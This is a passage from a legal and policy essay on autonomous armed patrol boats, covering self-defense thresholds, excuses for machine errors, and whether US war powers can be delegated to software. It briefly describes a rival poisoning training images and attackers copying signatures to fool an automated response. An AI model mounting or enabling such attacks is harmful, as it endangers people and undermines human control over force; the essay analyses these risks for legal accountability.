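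If the sinking falls below the threshold, the neighbor may protest, demand compensation and impose sanctions, but it may not retaliate with force. The threshold could keep a small automated clash from growing, because each side could lose a boat without either gaining the right to strike back. On the American view, any unlawful shot can give the other side that right, subject only to necessity and proportionality. This position helps the United States when someone attacks its ships, but here it would help the neighbor, because Washington could hardly argue that the deaths of four fishermen were too few to justify self-defense.

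Critics of the threshold argue that a hostile state could keep its attacks just below it. Some lawyers answer this by counting a series of attacks together. Roscini quotes Roberto Ago, who led the UN's work on state responsibility in the 1970s, as saying that a state facing successive attacks may take one much larger action to end them. Ago did not have software in mind, but if the patrol's boats shared an error and sank three fishing vessels in a week, the neighbor might reasonably take the sinkings for a campaign, even though nobody had planned one.

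### Can software judge necessity?

Deeks and colleagues divide automated self-defense against cyberattacks into three tasks. The program must decide whether the incoming operation is an armed attack or something less, choose a type of response the law allows for it, and keep that response necessary and proportionate. Programmers would have to turn disputed legal ideas into yes-or-no rules, and revise those rules whenever a new administration read the law differently.

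Roscini doubts that code can capture reasonableness, because the concept depends so heavily on context. Armed attacks since 1945 have also been too few and too varied to provide much training data. Necessity requires judging whether negotiation, sanctions or a demand to stop would work, which a boat's radar cannot measure. Proportionality would be easier to program if it meant matching the damage the enemy caused, since software can count sunken vessels. But such a rule could forbid the only effective defense, or permit more destruction after the danger had ended.

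Software can still apply a judgment that people have already made. When an attack is under way, lawyers presume almost conclusively that peaceful means will not stop it, so a commander can decide beforehand that shooting down an incoming missile is necessary. Deeks and colleagues would limit an automated cyber response to the minimum needed to halt the attack until a person can evaluate the situation, and would leave any wider counterattack to political and military leaders. The state would not have to predict every step the program takes, but it would need to be confident that each would be lawful. Such confidence is harder to have for the patrol than for missile defense, because the patrol's boats could often warn a craft or turn away instead of firing.

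### When a mistake might excuse the state

Deeks took up machine errors in a brief for Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a 2025 policy report from an Australian research project. The brief names three sources of error, which could arise on the patrol as follows:

- **Poor training.** The engineers never showed the software how local crews race toward a shoal of fish.
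- **Poisoned data.** A rival altered the training images so that trawlers looked like attack craft.
- **Interaction.** The patrol and an uncrewed vessel from the far shore each treated the other's warning as an attack.

Deeks argues that force resulting from such an error is likely to be wrongful unless the state made an "honest and objectively reasonable mistake" or has another recognized excuse. A mistake is honest if officials actually held the mistaken belief, and reasonable if a careful state would have held it too. If a human captain had been in command, lawyers would examine what the captain believed about the fishing vessel. Because no one on the patrol formed any belief about it, they would have to examine how officials built, tested and deployed the boats. In the poisoning case, much would depend on whether the Navy had protected its data and run tests that could reveal tampering.

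The main alternative excuse is *force majeure*, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond a state's control that makes it impossible to obey the law. *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* (Albader, 2023) examines whether it could cover errors by AI. A state cannot use this excuse if it helped cause the situation or accepted the risk of it, so an ordinary malfunction in a weapon it chose to deploy would rarely qualify.

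Most scholars think a state breaches Article 2(4) only if it intends to use force, though they disagree about what it must intend. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, would instead drop both intention and negligence and ask whether a reasonable state would have foreseen the harm. The table applies each theory to a state that wrongly tries to hit one of the far shore's warships, and to a weapon that fires by malfunction.

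| What a breach requires | Hits a fishing vessel from the far shore | Hits a third country's vessel | Fires by malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to hit that target | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Intent to use force against that state | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| Intent to use force at all | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| Foreseeable harm (Buchan) | Breach if foreseeable | Breach if foreseeable | Breach if foreseeable |

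State practice does not settle whether intent is required. In 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft using an outdated map bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. China did not specifically accuse the United States of breaching the ban on force, which many scholars take as evidence that intent is required. Buchan replies that China called the bombing an attack and a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not". Australia and New Zealand have said that the reasonably expected effects of a cyber operation count, even if nobody intended them. Their statements are clearer than China's reaction to the embassy bombing, but they concern cyber operations, so applying them to armed boats is an inference.

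Buchan's approach has a practical advantage, because the neighbor would not have to prove what officials in Washington were thinking. *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) notes that opaque, autonomous systems make mental states hard or even impossible to determine. The International Court of Justice has also called the necessity requirement "strict and objective", which seems to leave little room for an honest mistake.

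### If the Navy knew the error rate

The two tests differ most when a state has been careful but knows that some errors will remain. Suppose the patrol meets 500 craft a day for 30 days, or 15,000 craft, nearly all of them innocent. If trials showed that the software mistakes one innocent craft in 1,000 for an attacker, officials should expect about 15 wrongful attacks. At an error rate of one in 18,000, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is still about 57 percent. At one in a million, it is about 1.5 percent.

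At either of the first two rates, an official who had read the test report could not honestly claim to have believed that the boats would fire only on attackers. The official would have known that the boats were likely to hit a vessel that was not attacking, even without knowing which one, and so would have been closer to accepting a risk than to making a mistake of fact.

Human sentries make errors too, and armies roughly know how often. If any known error rate ruled out the excuse of mistake, a state that posted armed guards at a border would have to answer for every honest misjudgment they made. Deeks and colleagues therefore say that a state's duty of care concerns its process, so an algorithm, like a person, may "get it wrong" without making the state legally responsible. The 2025 brief in Erskine's report recommends replacing people with machines only if the machines are more accurate.

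Being more accurate than people shouldn't be enough by itself. A reasonable state would also consider its alternatives, and the Navy could limit the boats to missile defense at the risk of losing a few machines. Given that option, knowingly accepting a 57 percent chance of killing innocent people seems unreasonable, even if a nervous crew would have done worse. The Navy would have a much better case if the chance were one in a million.

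Under Buchan's test, careful preparation does not excuse a state that should still have foreseen the harm. Buchan doesn't say how likely harm must be to count as foreseeable, so it is unclear how the test applies to the one-in-a-million case. But on Buchan's account, governments can't avoid testing and then plead ignorance, because almost anything an inadequately tested system does becomes foreseeable. The same reasoning makes a second accident harder to excuse than the first, particularly if the Navy keeps running the software unchanged.

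### What each side may do after the sinking

If the boat is still firing when the neighbor's warship arrives, the warship has a strong case for disabling it. Under the court's view, the neighbor would have to argue that the attack was grave enough, but few governments would expect their navy to watch while a machine killed fishermen. The case holds even if the U.S. Navy's mistake was reasonable, because the people under fire need not let the boat kill them.

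The question is harder once the boat stops attacking. If the other nine boats remain active with the same software, the neighbor can argue that it must destroy them because they may sink another vessel tomorrow. That argument is much weaker if the United States has already disarmed the boats and begun to withdraw them. In either situation, attacking an American base hundreds of kilometers away would be hard to justify. Roscini cites a case in which the court rejected Uganda's claim that it was acting in self-defense when it seized airports and towns far from its border.

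The United States may not use force against a lawful act of self-defense, so if the warship is lawfully stopping the boat, the rest of the patrol has no right to fire on the warship. But the other boats would detect an attack on an American vessel, which their orders treat as a hostile act, and their sensor data would not show that an American mistake began the exchange. An automatic halt covering the whole patrol after any boat's first shot would keep them from firing on the warship. If the neighbor instead attacked a crewed destroyer after the danger had passed, the destroyer could defend itself.

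A rule that readily excuses mistakes could make this exchange worse. The neighbor's commander might reasonably but wrongly believe that the sinking was the start of a planned attack, and strike the destroyer. If the law excused both errors, the two states could be fighting without either having broken the law. A strict rule would avoid that, but it could discourage a government from admitting its error while an admission might still prevent a war.

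### How an apology could remove the case for force

A prompt explanation can affect the neighbor's legal right to fight back as well as its willingness to do so. Force is necessary only if nothing else will work, and a credible promise that the boats will not fire again gives the neighbor an alternative. An apology alone would not be enough if the patrol stayed active. The United States would have to disarm the boats, let the neighbor watch them leave, and perhaps share the radar track and the firing log. The Navy may hesitate to show a rival how its software chooses targets, but it could reveal what happened that night without handing over the code.

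Roscini adds that a victim state should normally demand an end to the attack before using force, unless the demand would be pointless. An automated defense system would have to issue that demand itself or leave a person time to do so. If the neighbor's defenses fire back within seconds, even an immediate American apology would come too late to prevent it.

Several governments have accepted an explanation for a mistaken attack, or at least not retaliated. Iraq apologized for its 1987 attack on the USS Stark, called it a mistake, and later agreed to pay about $27 million to the victims' families. The United States did not strike back, but it favored Iraq in the war with Iran and had reasons to avoid a quarrel. The accidental launch of an Indian missile into Pakistan in March 2022 is a closer comparison, because the two countries are nuclear-armed rivals. India took two days to acknowledge the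 launch and express regret. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation, but did not retaliate. The missile killed nobody, which made restraint easier than it would be after the deaths of four fishermen.

The 2025 brief in Erskine's report predicts that adversaries may forgive machine errors less readily than human ones. The neighbor would have good reason to react this way, because a navy can relieve a captain who misjudged one vessel, but a software fault may be present in every boat still at sea.

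If the sinking was wrongful, the United States must stop the conduct and make full reparation, which can include compensation and a formal apology. It could also pay without admitting that it broke the law. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran rejected the American explanation and argued that even a genuine misidentification would have been grossly negligent. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families without accepting legal liability. A settlement that takes eight years comes far too late to stop an exchange of fire, but a government can offer money on the first day and argue about fault later.

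## Does the US Constitution allow the decision to use force to be delegated to an algorithm?

Other governments can hold the United States responsible for the patrol's shot without knowing which American, or which machine, picked the target, but under the US Constitution it matters who had the power to pick it. Congress has the power to declare war and the president commands the armed forces, but neither chose to fire on the nineteenth night. If the shot was lawful, someone who held the power to use force must have delegated it. Congress can delegate power to the president, the president to officers, and an officer perhaps to software. Nobody can delegate more power than they have, so later delegations cannot supply power that an earlier one did not pass on.

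No court has ruled on whether the decision to use force can be delegated to software, and judges usually refuse to hear war powers cases. In practice, government lawyers and members of Congress answer the question, and they have to argue from cases about other subjects, including tariffs and telephone subsidies.

### What Congress can hand to the president

Lawyers mostly argue about wars that presidents start alone, but Ramsey and Waxman point out in *Delegating War Powers* (2024) that Congress authorized every major American war of the previous sixty years: Vietnam, the Gulf War of 1991, Afghanistan and Iraq. None of these authorizations was itself a decision to go to war. In 2002, for example, Congress let the president use force against Iraq "as he determines to be necessary and appropriate", which left him to decide whether to fight. Ramsey and Waxman therefore think the more practical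 question is how much of its power to start wars Congress may delegate.

For most of American history, Congress delegated very little of its power to start wars. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, Pierce Butler of South Carolina proposed letting the president decide on war. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts replied that he had never expected to hear such a motion in a republic. But the delegates do not appear to have discussed whether Congress could later hand the power over by statute. Before 1860 such statutes were rare and narrow, and some drew strong objections. From the Civil War through the Second World War, Congress delegated almost none of this power, even as the country became a world power. Broad delegation became normal only in the Cold War, when Congress faced problems the founders could hardly have imagined, such as nuclear deterrence.

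Ramsey and Waxman conclude that this history gives little support to two common views, that Congress can delegate the war power more freely than its other powers and that it cannot delegate that power at all. Beach argues in *Authorization and Delegation* that today's broad authorizations depart from historical practice and from the Constitution's text.

Current law lets Congress delegate broadly. Congress may not give away its power to legislate, but it may leave decisions to the president if a statute supplies an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and some boundaries. The Supreme Court has only twice struck down statutes for lacking one, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Ramsey and Waxman expect that, under this test, Congress could not let the president start wars anywhere for any reason, but that an authorization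 for one region or one kind of threat would easily pass.

The Court kept the test in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about the fees that fund telephone and internet subsidies. Justice Brett Kavanaugh added that the doctrine plays "an even more limited role" in national security, because the president has his own constitutional powers there. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who dissented and wants much stricter limits on delegation in domestic matters, has also accepted that the limits may be looser where the president's own powers are involved.

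Eight months later, the justices argued about war in a tariff case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The Supreme Court held that a law letting the president "regulate" imports in an emergency did not allow tariffs. Part of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims an extraordinary power from a statute must show that Congress clearly granted it. Only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that part, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

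Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. Roberts rejected that exception for tariffs, because the president has no tariff power of his own in peacetime, but did not decide whether it covers other foreign affairs powers. Gorsuch would ask whether the powers of Congress and the president overlap. Once Congress authorizes force abroad, he wrote, the president's power as commander in chief is also involved, so the doctrine may apply less strictly.

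Justice Clarence Thomas went furthest, arguing that Congress may delegate most of its powers, including power over external affairs, but not the power to make rules for depriving people of life, liberty or property. Gorsuch replied that this theory would let Congress give away the power to declare war, perhaps permanently. To take a power back, Congress must pass a new law, and it can override a president's veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

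A writer for The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog run mostly by law professors, came to find the theory persuasive because many of Congress's powers once belonged to the British king. *In Tariffs Dissent, Clarence Thomas Embraced a Dangerous Theory of Executive Power* (Root, 2026) counters that the framers gave those powers to Congress anyway. *Delegating National Security* (Knowles, 2021) had argued earlier that a national security exception would defeat the nondelegation doctrine's purpose of protecting liberty and the separation of powers.

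For now, the Supreme Court seems unlikely to strike down a statute that lets the Navy use force against particular threats in a particular strait, and Congress could probably even mention uncrewed boats in it. In the patrol case, however, Congress has passed no such statute, so the president must rely on powers that come directly from the Constitution.

### What the president can do alone

On August 17, 1787, the delegates in Philadelphia changed Congress's power to "make" war into a power to "declare" war. According to James Madison's notes, the purpose was to leave the president free to repel sudden attacks. Nearly everyone accepts that the president has this power, but its extent is disputed. DiPippa's *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution* describes how the idea of defensive war grew after 1945, as the United States acquired allies and bases around the world. Presidents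 could then claim to be repelling an attack in more places.

DiPippa reviews a scholarly debate about nuclear weapons that applies well to automatic fire. Raoul Berger, a constitutional historian, held that the power to repel an attack is not a general power to conduct a war, and that Congress keeps its role after the first shot. Jeremy Stone, of the Federation of American Scientists, accepted that a president could answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, but argued that using them against a conventional attack would be "an entirely new war in common-sense terms". Stone also pointed out that releasing tactical nuclear weapons to defend a NATO ally would take several hours, long enough to consult Congress.

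The law professor John Norton Moore disagreed. In his view, once another nation attacks, the president may fight it with any weapon whose use Congress has not prohibited, including a nuclear one. William Borden, a lawyer who wrote soon after the Second World War, took a more extreme position. He thought nuclear war could come so suddenly that presidents should always hold the powers they normally have only in a declared war. That would leave Congress with no say over war, even in peacetime.

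All of these writers would presumably let the boats shoot down an incoming missile, but they would disagree about an automatic strike on the port it came from. Berger and Stone consider the size of the response, while Moore gives more weight to the fact that the other state attacked first. The fishing vessel that approaches too fast is a harder case for all of them, because there is no attack to repel. A president would have to argue that the power to repel attacks also covers reasonable mistakes. It must cover some, since no captain is always right, but a mistake is easier to defend when waiting would have risked the lives of people on the ship.

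### What the president can hand to officers

No president can personally command every ship, and courts have accepted since the early nineteenth century that presidents act through subordinates. A 1950 law, now section 301 of title 3 of the US Code, provides one way to delegate. The president may authorize the head of a department, or any official whose appointment needs the Senate's consent, to perform a function that the law gives to the president. The president must do this in writing, publish the authorization in the Federal Register, and remain responsible for what the official does. The president can also attach conditions or revoke the authorization at any time.

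The statute does not fit military orders well. It covers functions that belong to the president "by law", and it is debatable whether that includes powers that come from the Constitution. A neighboring section preserves any inherent right the president has to delegate, so a commander in chief doesn't need the statute to give orders to an admiral. The statute also requires delegations to be published in the Federal Register, where secret orders on the use of force do not appear. Section 301 cannot authorize delegating anything to software, because software is not an official whom the Senate confirms.

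The president must exercise some powers personally. Aides may draft a pardon, recommend a judicial nominee or advise a veto, but the president must decide. In *Runkle v. United States* (1887), the Supreme Court held that an army major had never been lawfully dismissed, because the record did not show that the president had personally reviewed the court-martial's sentence.

The Justice Department applied this distinction to a machine in 2005. It advised that a president may have someone else affix the signature to a bill, for example with an autopen, a device that copies handwriting, but must personally decide to approve the bill. President Obama signed a law with an autopen while in France in 2011. Telling an aide to run the autopen on every bill under fifty pages would be different, because the president would never have considered the bills. The patrol's orders look more like that instruction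 than like Obama's signature.

A defensive shot, though, cannot wait for the president to decide personally. The decision to begin hostilities that are likely to become a war is a stronger candidate for a power that only the president can exercise. It requires weighing the national interest, the other state's probable reaction and the need for a vote in Congress, which a fleet commander is poorly placed to do. No court has said that the president must make this decision personally, and Eisenhower's advance instructions on using nuclear weapons suggest that presidents have not always treated it that way.

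*(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* (Deeks 2024) examines the drawbacks of such subdelegation. It can spread responsibility so widely that voters don't know whom to blame. A subordinate may not do what the president wanted, or may be less aware of other foreign policy concerns, such as talks with the state on the far shore. Delegating the power below the secretary of defense also moves it from civilians to the military. Deeks found that Congress, and sometimes even the president, does not know the full range of delegations in force. A new president could therefore inherit orders to use force without having considered them.

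### The case that software is only an instrument

An officer who lawfully has the power to fire may use a weapon to do so. On one view, activating the weapon involves no third transfer, because a weapon holds no authority. A sailor who lays a mine has decided to sink whatever ship sets it off, and nobody thinks the mine has received a share of the president's war power. On this view, the patrol's software is a more elaborate trigger, set off by speed, distance and heading.

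Older law on conditional decisions gives this view some support. In *Learning Resources*, Gorsuch cites an 1815 statute that repealed certain shipping duties whenever the president was satisfied that another country had dropped its own. Congress had made the policy, and the president only had to find a fact. Similarly, under the order to the boats, a commander decides that a particular kind of approach justifies fire, and the sensors establish whether one is happening.

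A weapon does not become a decision-maker just because its behavior is unpredictable. An officer who fires unguided rockets cannot know exactly where each will land, and the handler of a guard dog cannot know whom it will bite, but both are still responsible for the result. An officer who accepts a known chance of error has decided, perhaps badly, how much risk is acceptable.

This view also keeps a person accountable, because the Navy can court-martial an officer who activated the boats carelessly. If the law treated software as the decision-maker, commanders would have an excuse whenever it killed the wrong people.

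### The case that software receives real authority

The opposing view focuses on what the officer did not decide. In *Delegating War Initiation to Machines*, which UVA Law summarizes, Deeks considers a nuclear command system that determines for itself when to launch against an apparent attack. She thinks this may amount to delegating the decision to a machine, but does not call it unconstitutional. She urges states to first check whether their own law permits it, and wants Congress to require strong oversight.

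Lawyers who think the Constitution forbids delegating the decision to use force to an algorithm could rely on the rules about federal officers. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law must be an officer, appointed in the way the Constitution prescribes. Officers take an oath and can refuse an unlawful order, and their superiors can question them, relieve them of duty or punish them. The lawyers could argue that if only an officer may decide to fire on another state's vessel, that decision cannot be left to software.

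On this view the mine is a poor comparison, because the person who lays it knows what will set it off. A model trained on thousands of recorded encounters might classify a craft as hostile because of a combination of movements that nobody at the Navy had considered. The officer who activated the boats decided only to accept whatever targets the model picked, not that those movements justified killing people. This is close to what a president does when delegating to a general.

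This argument also has problems. The rules on appointments govern people who hold offices, and no court has applied them to a machine. Soldiers who are not officers in the constitutional sense shoot on orders, so not every decision to shoot can require an officer. A court might ask only whether some officer remained in control.

*Consumers' Research* is a rough analogy for that question, although the case did not involve software. The Federal Communications Commission relies on a private company to estimate the costs and revenues from which it calculates the subsidy fees. The Court treated this as permissible help because the commission appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures. The resulting fee rate counts as approved unless the commission changes it within 14 days of publishing it.

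An officer supervising the patrol also approves each shot by staying silent. The commission's staff can check a spreadsheet in fourteen days, but an officer who has four seconds and sees one word on a screen can check almost nothing. Silence should count as approval only when the person has enough time and information to object.

### Where the line might fall

The two views agree about a simple mine, and probably also about a machine that a president told to "protect American interests in the strait". For weapons between these extremes, much depends on how well the person who activates the weapon understands what it will do. The Navy could test this by showing the officer records of 100 realistic encounters, asking in which of them the boats would fire, and then running the software on the same records.

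A high score would not mean much if most of the encounters were easy to predict. If the boats would fire in only 5 of the 100, an officer who predicted that they would never fire would still be right 95 times. The test should therefore focus on approaches that would make a reasonable captain hesitate. If the officer is often wrong about those, the software is determining outcomes that the officer has not considered.

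Being able to predict what a weapon will do is also not enough, because an officer might know for certain that the boats will sink every vessel they meet and still have no power to order that. It would be reasonable to treat software as an instrument only if an officer with the power to order this use of force has decided which circumstances justify it and understands the weapon well enough to know when it will fire. No court has adopted such a test, but it addresses the main concern of each view. In the patrol example, the same boats can pass or fail the test, depending on whether the officer meets these conditions.

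| What the boats do | Who decided that force was justified | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot down an incoming missile | The officer who activated the defense | Instrument |
| Fire on a craft within speed and distance limits that the fleet commander studied and approved | The fleet commander | Instrument |
| Fire under limits that only a contractor's engineers understand | The engineers | Delegation to private people |
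| Fire when a trained model rates an approach as hostile for reasons no officer could anticipate | No officer | Delegation to software |
| Strike the craft's home port | No one with power to start a war | Outside the officer's authority, whatever the weapon |

Even simple software can fail the test if only the contractor understands the limits it applies. Someone had to decide that 15 meters per second was hostile and 14 was not. If an engineer at a private company chose that figure and no commander thought about it, a private employee has helped define when the United States uses force. This is fairly easy to fix, since a commander can review, change and sign the limits.

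A trained model is harder to fix. Commanders could restrict it to tasks where its mistakes cannot start a fight, such as deciding which craft to film. Or they could let it only block shots that the simpler rule would allow, which adds no power to use force. Blocking shots would recover a little of the captain's discretion, but it could also leave a boat undefended.

Even if each transfer is lawful, a critic could object to the whole chain. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Consumers' Research*, holding that Congress's broad grant and the commission's reliance on a private company were unconstitutional together, even if neither was alone. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the limits on the two kinds of delegation protect against different dangers. It distinguished an earlier case in which two layers of job protection both weakened the president's control over the same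 officials, so that each layer made the other's effect worse. The patrol looks more like that earlier case, because a vague statute, a secret order to a fleet commander and software nobody fully understands would all weaken elected officials' control over the decision to fire.

A government can set limits on delegation without waiting for a court. In a brief for Erskine's report, Deeks recommended that Australia's defense department urge senior leaders to give clear instructions on whether domestic law allows them to delegate decisions to use force to autonomous systems, and by what standards. An American president could give similar instructions, but the next president could withdraw them.

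### How far Congress may restrict the commander in chief

Suppose Congress barred uncrewed Navy boats from firing on craft with people aboard in peacetime unless an officer approved the shot. The president might object that the law interferes with the power to command. Lawyers usually start with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has become the standard guide. Under his framework, presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when Congress has forbidden it. In that last case, the president wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

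*Little v. Barreme* (1804) shows that Congress can sometimes control quite specific uses of naval force. In 1799, during an undeclared naval war with France, Congress let the Navy seize American ships sailing to French ports. President Adams's navy secretary told captains to seize ships sailing to or from them. Captain George Little seized the *Flying Fish*, which was coming from a French port and turned out to be Danish. Chief Justice John Marshall held that the executive's instructions could not make the seizure lawful, and Little had to pay damages. Marshall suggested that the president might have had the power to order such seizures if Congress had said nothing, but Congress had authorized seizures only of ships sailing to French ports.

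If Congress could tell captains which heading justified a seizure, it can probably also limit which headings and speeds justify automatic fire. Captain Little was stopping merchant ships rather than defending himself. That difference is a reason to write an exception for real attacks, but it doesn't mean Congress has no power over the boats.

David Barron and Martin Lederman reached a similar conclusion in their two-part 2008 history, *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb*. They found little evidence that the founders wanted to put the conduct of military campaigns beyond the reach of statutes. For more than a century, presidents mostly obeyed laws they disliked or argued that the laws didn't apply, rather than claiming a right to disregard them. Broad claims to such a right became common only after 1950. Barron and Lederman do accept one firm limit on Congress, which may not take command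 away from the president and give it to someone the president cannot direct.

The executive branch has often taken a broader view of the president's power. Its lawyers cite an 1866 opinion in which Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". Two weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Justice Department advised that no statute could limit the president's choice of how and when to respond to terrorism. In the nuclear debate that DiPippa describes, Robert Turner, a specialist in national security law, called limits on the commander in chief "flagrantly unconstitutional". He thought impeachment was the only constitutional remedy when a president wrongly starts a war.

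This objection has some force against laws that dictate tactics, but few rules about weapons do that. A legislature cannot foresee a battle, and a statute telling a captain to turn left when attacked would be foolish and legally doubtful. Moore also warned that limits on nuclear use could weaken deterrence. The Constitution gives Congress the power to fund the Navy and to make rules "for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces", and a general rule on when uncrewed boats may fire by themselves fits that language comfortably. Stephen Carter's middle position on nuclear weapons also works here. The president may act to defend the country when Congress has been silent, but Congress may restrict how the president does so.

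Congress's constitutional position would be weakest if it banned automatic fire against missiles heading for a crewed ship, because the ban could stop the president from repelling a sudden attack and leave sailors to die. A ban on automatic counterattacks would be easier to justify constitutionally, since it would still allow automatic interception and leave time for a person to order a counterattack. A rule protecting people in small craft from uncrewed boats would be easier still to justify, because it would rarely stop the Navy from saving an American life. Refusing to buy the uncrewed boats raises the fewest constitutional problems.

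Congress could also control who decides. A law might require the president or a Senate-confirmed civilian to sign an order before anyone activates an autonomous weapon near a rival's forces, and to renew that order every week. Section 301 of title 3 already attaches conditions to presidential delegation. Congress could not give the power to sign to an independent official, because of the limit Barron and Lederman describe. It also could not reserve a veto for one of its committees, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress must pass a law, and present it to the president, to change what executive officials may do.

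Procedural rules are easier to defend because they leave the president free to choose. Rudesill, in *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, proposes such rules for nuclear weapons and points to existing laws on covert action and foreign intelligence surveillance. Those laws require officials to follow certain steps first, with room to act in an emergency, but do not decide which operations are wise. Rudesill's plan would give officials from several departments time to compare nuclear and non-nuclear options when no attack is imminent, while still allowing a quick response to an actual or imminent nuclear attack. He wants the rules in a statute because presidents can waive rules they made themselves. A president could also waive the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

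An even milder measure would require the president to report any delegation that could lead to armed conflict. Deeks raises this as a fallback if Congress cannot limit the delegations themselves. A reporting requirement would not restrict anyone's power to fire weapons, although presidents have sometimes resisted seemingly reasonable limits in this area.

Rudesill admits that no law can guarantee stopping a determined president, but thinks a statute would give officers better grounds to resist an impulsive or illegal order. The boats have no one aboard to refuse such an order, so a law that relies on refusal must apply to the people who approve the software and switch it on, before the boats are operating on their own in the strait.

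## How could a legislature authorize such force in advance?

Congress cannot vote on each shot the patrol fires, so lawmakers who want a part in the decision must pass a standing authorization before the boats sail. A standing authorization is a statute that permits force in advance if stated conditions are met.

In *Taiwan, War Powers, and Constitutional Crisis*, Anderson describes the problem of when Congress should authorize a war over Taiwan. If Congress acts early, it has to write a broad authorization because it doesn't know what form the threat will take. If it waits for details, it may have to debate during a crisis, when members tend to drop reporting requirements and other safeguards that take time to argue over.

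Anderson suggests preparing the vote in advance. Each chamber would change its rules to require a vote on a prewritten authorization within 24 hours of the president certifying that an attack on Taiwan was imminent or under way. The authorization would soon lapse unless Congress renewed it. Congress could use this procedure to control the decision to activate a drone swarm while an invasion fleet assembles, though not each individual shot.

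Singh (2018), in *Unchecked and Unbalanced?*, finds no way that is both constitutional and practical for Congress to share the decision to use nuclear weapons first, largely because deadlock or open dissent would make American threats less credible. That concern also applies to a war with China, but hardly to a fight involving ten boats in a strait.

### What the statute would have to settle

An authorization for armed machines would need to fix at least these points:

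- the adversary, either by name or by what it does
- the area in which the machines may fire
- the type of target, such as missiles, uncrewed craft or warships
- the permitted effects, from jamming a radio to sinking a ship
- the duration, meaning how long a weapon may stay active before a person renews its orders
- the expiry date of the law itself
- hard stops, meaning events after which the machines must hold fire until a human decides again

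Software can apply some of these limits far more reliably than others. It can usually determine the boat's location, the time and how many missiles the boat has fired, but it can only estimate who is approaching and whether the craft is a warship. A careful law would therefore rely mostly on limits on location, time and the number of missiles fired, and would not assume that the software identifies targets correctly.

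Deeks proposed most of these limits in 2020 for autonomous cyber tools. Under her proposal, legislatures would first decide whether to accept such tools at all. Those that do would define the settings, adversaries and foreseeable effects they will tolerate. They would also require compliance with international law and make the executive build in hard stops on escalation. She thinks legislators can make these decisions without being software experts.

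Some of the methods Deeks collects would also suit the patrol. A law could cap the amount of force a system may use, or require separate approval for each kind of operation. It could also require systems to be decoupled, so that one boat's alarm doesn't make the other nine fire. Deeks also suggests requiring that the effects of autonomous cyber operations be reversible. For example, a program can encrypt an attacker's files and unlock them later. Sinking a trawler can't be reversed, so the nearest equivalent at sea would be to let the boats warn, jam or block a craft automatically and to allow automatic gunfire in far fewer cases.

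### Section 1642 and the four named states

Congress has already passed a law of this kind for cyber operations. Section 1642 of the fiscal 2019 defense act applies when the president and the secretary of defense determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is waging an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" on the United States in cyberspace. They may then have US Cyber Command take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" to disrupt, defeat and deter the attacks. The law professor Robert Chesney, whom Deeks quotes, called the section an authorization for the use of military force "of a very narrow and specific variety".

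The section's best feature is that senior officials must find that a campaign exists before anyone may respond. They don't have to approve each response, so an automated system could in principle act within a decision they had already made. But a rival's hacking may continue for years, and the section sets no date by which officials must review their finding. It also doesn't confine the response to computers in the four countries. If Russian hackers worked through a rented server in a neutral state, that server would be in "foreign cyberspace" too.

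Deeks points out that naming adversaries may restrict automation more than Congress intended. Section 1642 requires officials to know who is behind the campaign, but a program that strikes back at whatever is attacking it may be unable to identify the attacker. The government would have trouble relying on the section for such a program unless the program responded only to attacks with the technical signatures of the four states.

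Another danger is that a fifth state that wanted a clash between the United States and Iran could imitate those signatures to make its own attack look Iranian. Deeks warns that an authorization limited to named states may encourage such staged attacks, because attackers would know which states to imitate.

This could make a system that had tested well less accurate, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the named states carry out 200 of every 1,000 serious attacks, and the program recognizes 198 of them. It also finds the same signatures in 2 percent of the other 800, or 16 attacks. About 7 percent of its responses then hit the wrong party. But the law gives other attackers a reason to deceive the program. If they learn to copy the signatures and succeed in 10 percent of their attacks, the same software makes 80 mistakes, and 29 percent of its responses hit the wrong party.

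Congress could keep the list of states secret, but then voters would not know which states their government had permission to attack. A better solution is to write into law the rule that Feaver and Geers favor, which allows automatic blocking but no serious retaliation until someone has identified the attacker. The patrol has a similar problem at sea, where a rival could send a craft under another country's flag.

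The government also has other sources of authority, so section 1642 gives permission without clearly forbidding anything else. The Congressional Research Service (2020) lists it beside section 1632 of the same act, which affirms that the military may conduct cyber operations short of hostilities. Deeks adds that a president could rely on constitutional powers if the attacker was not one of the four countries that section 1642 names.

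### The Taiwan Invasion Prevention Act

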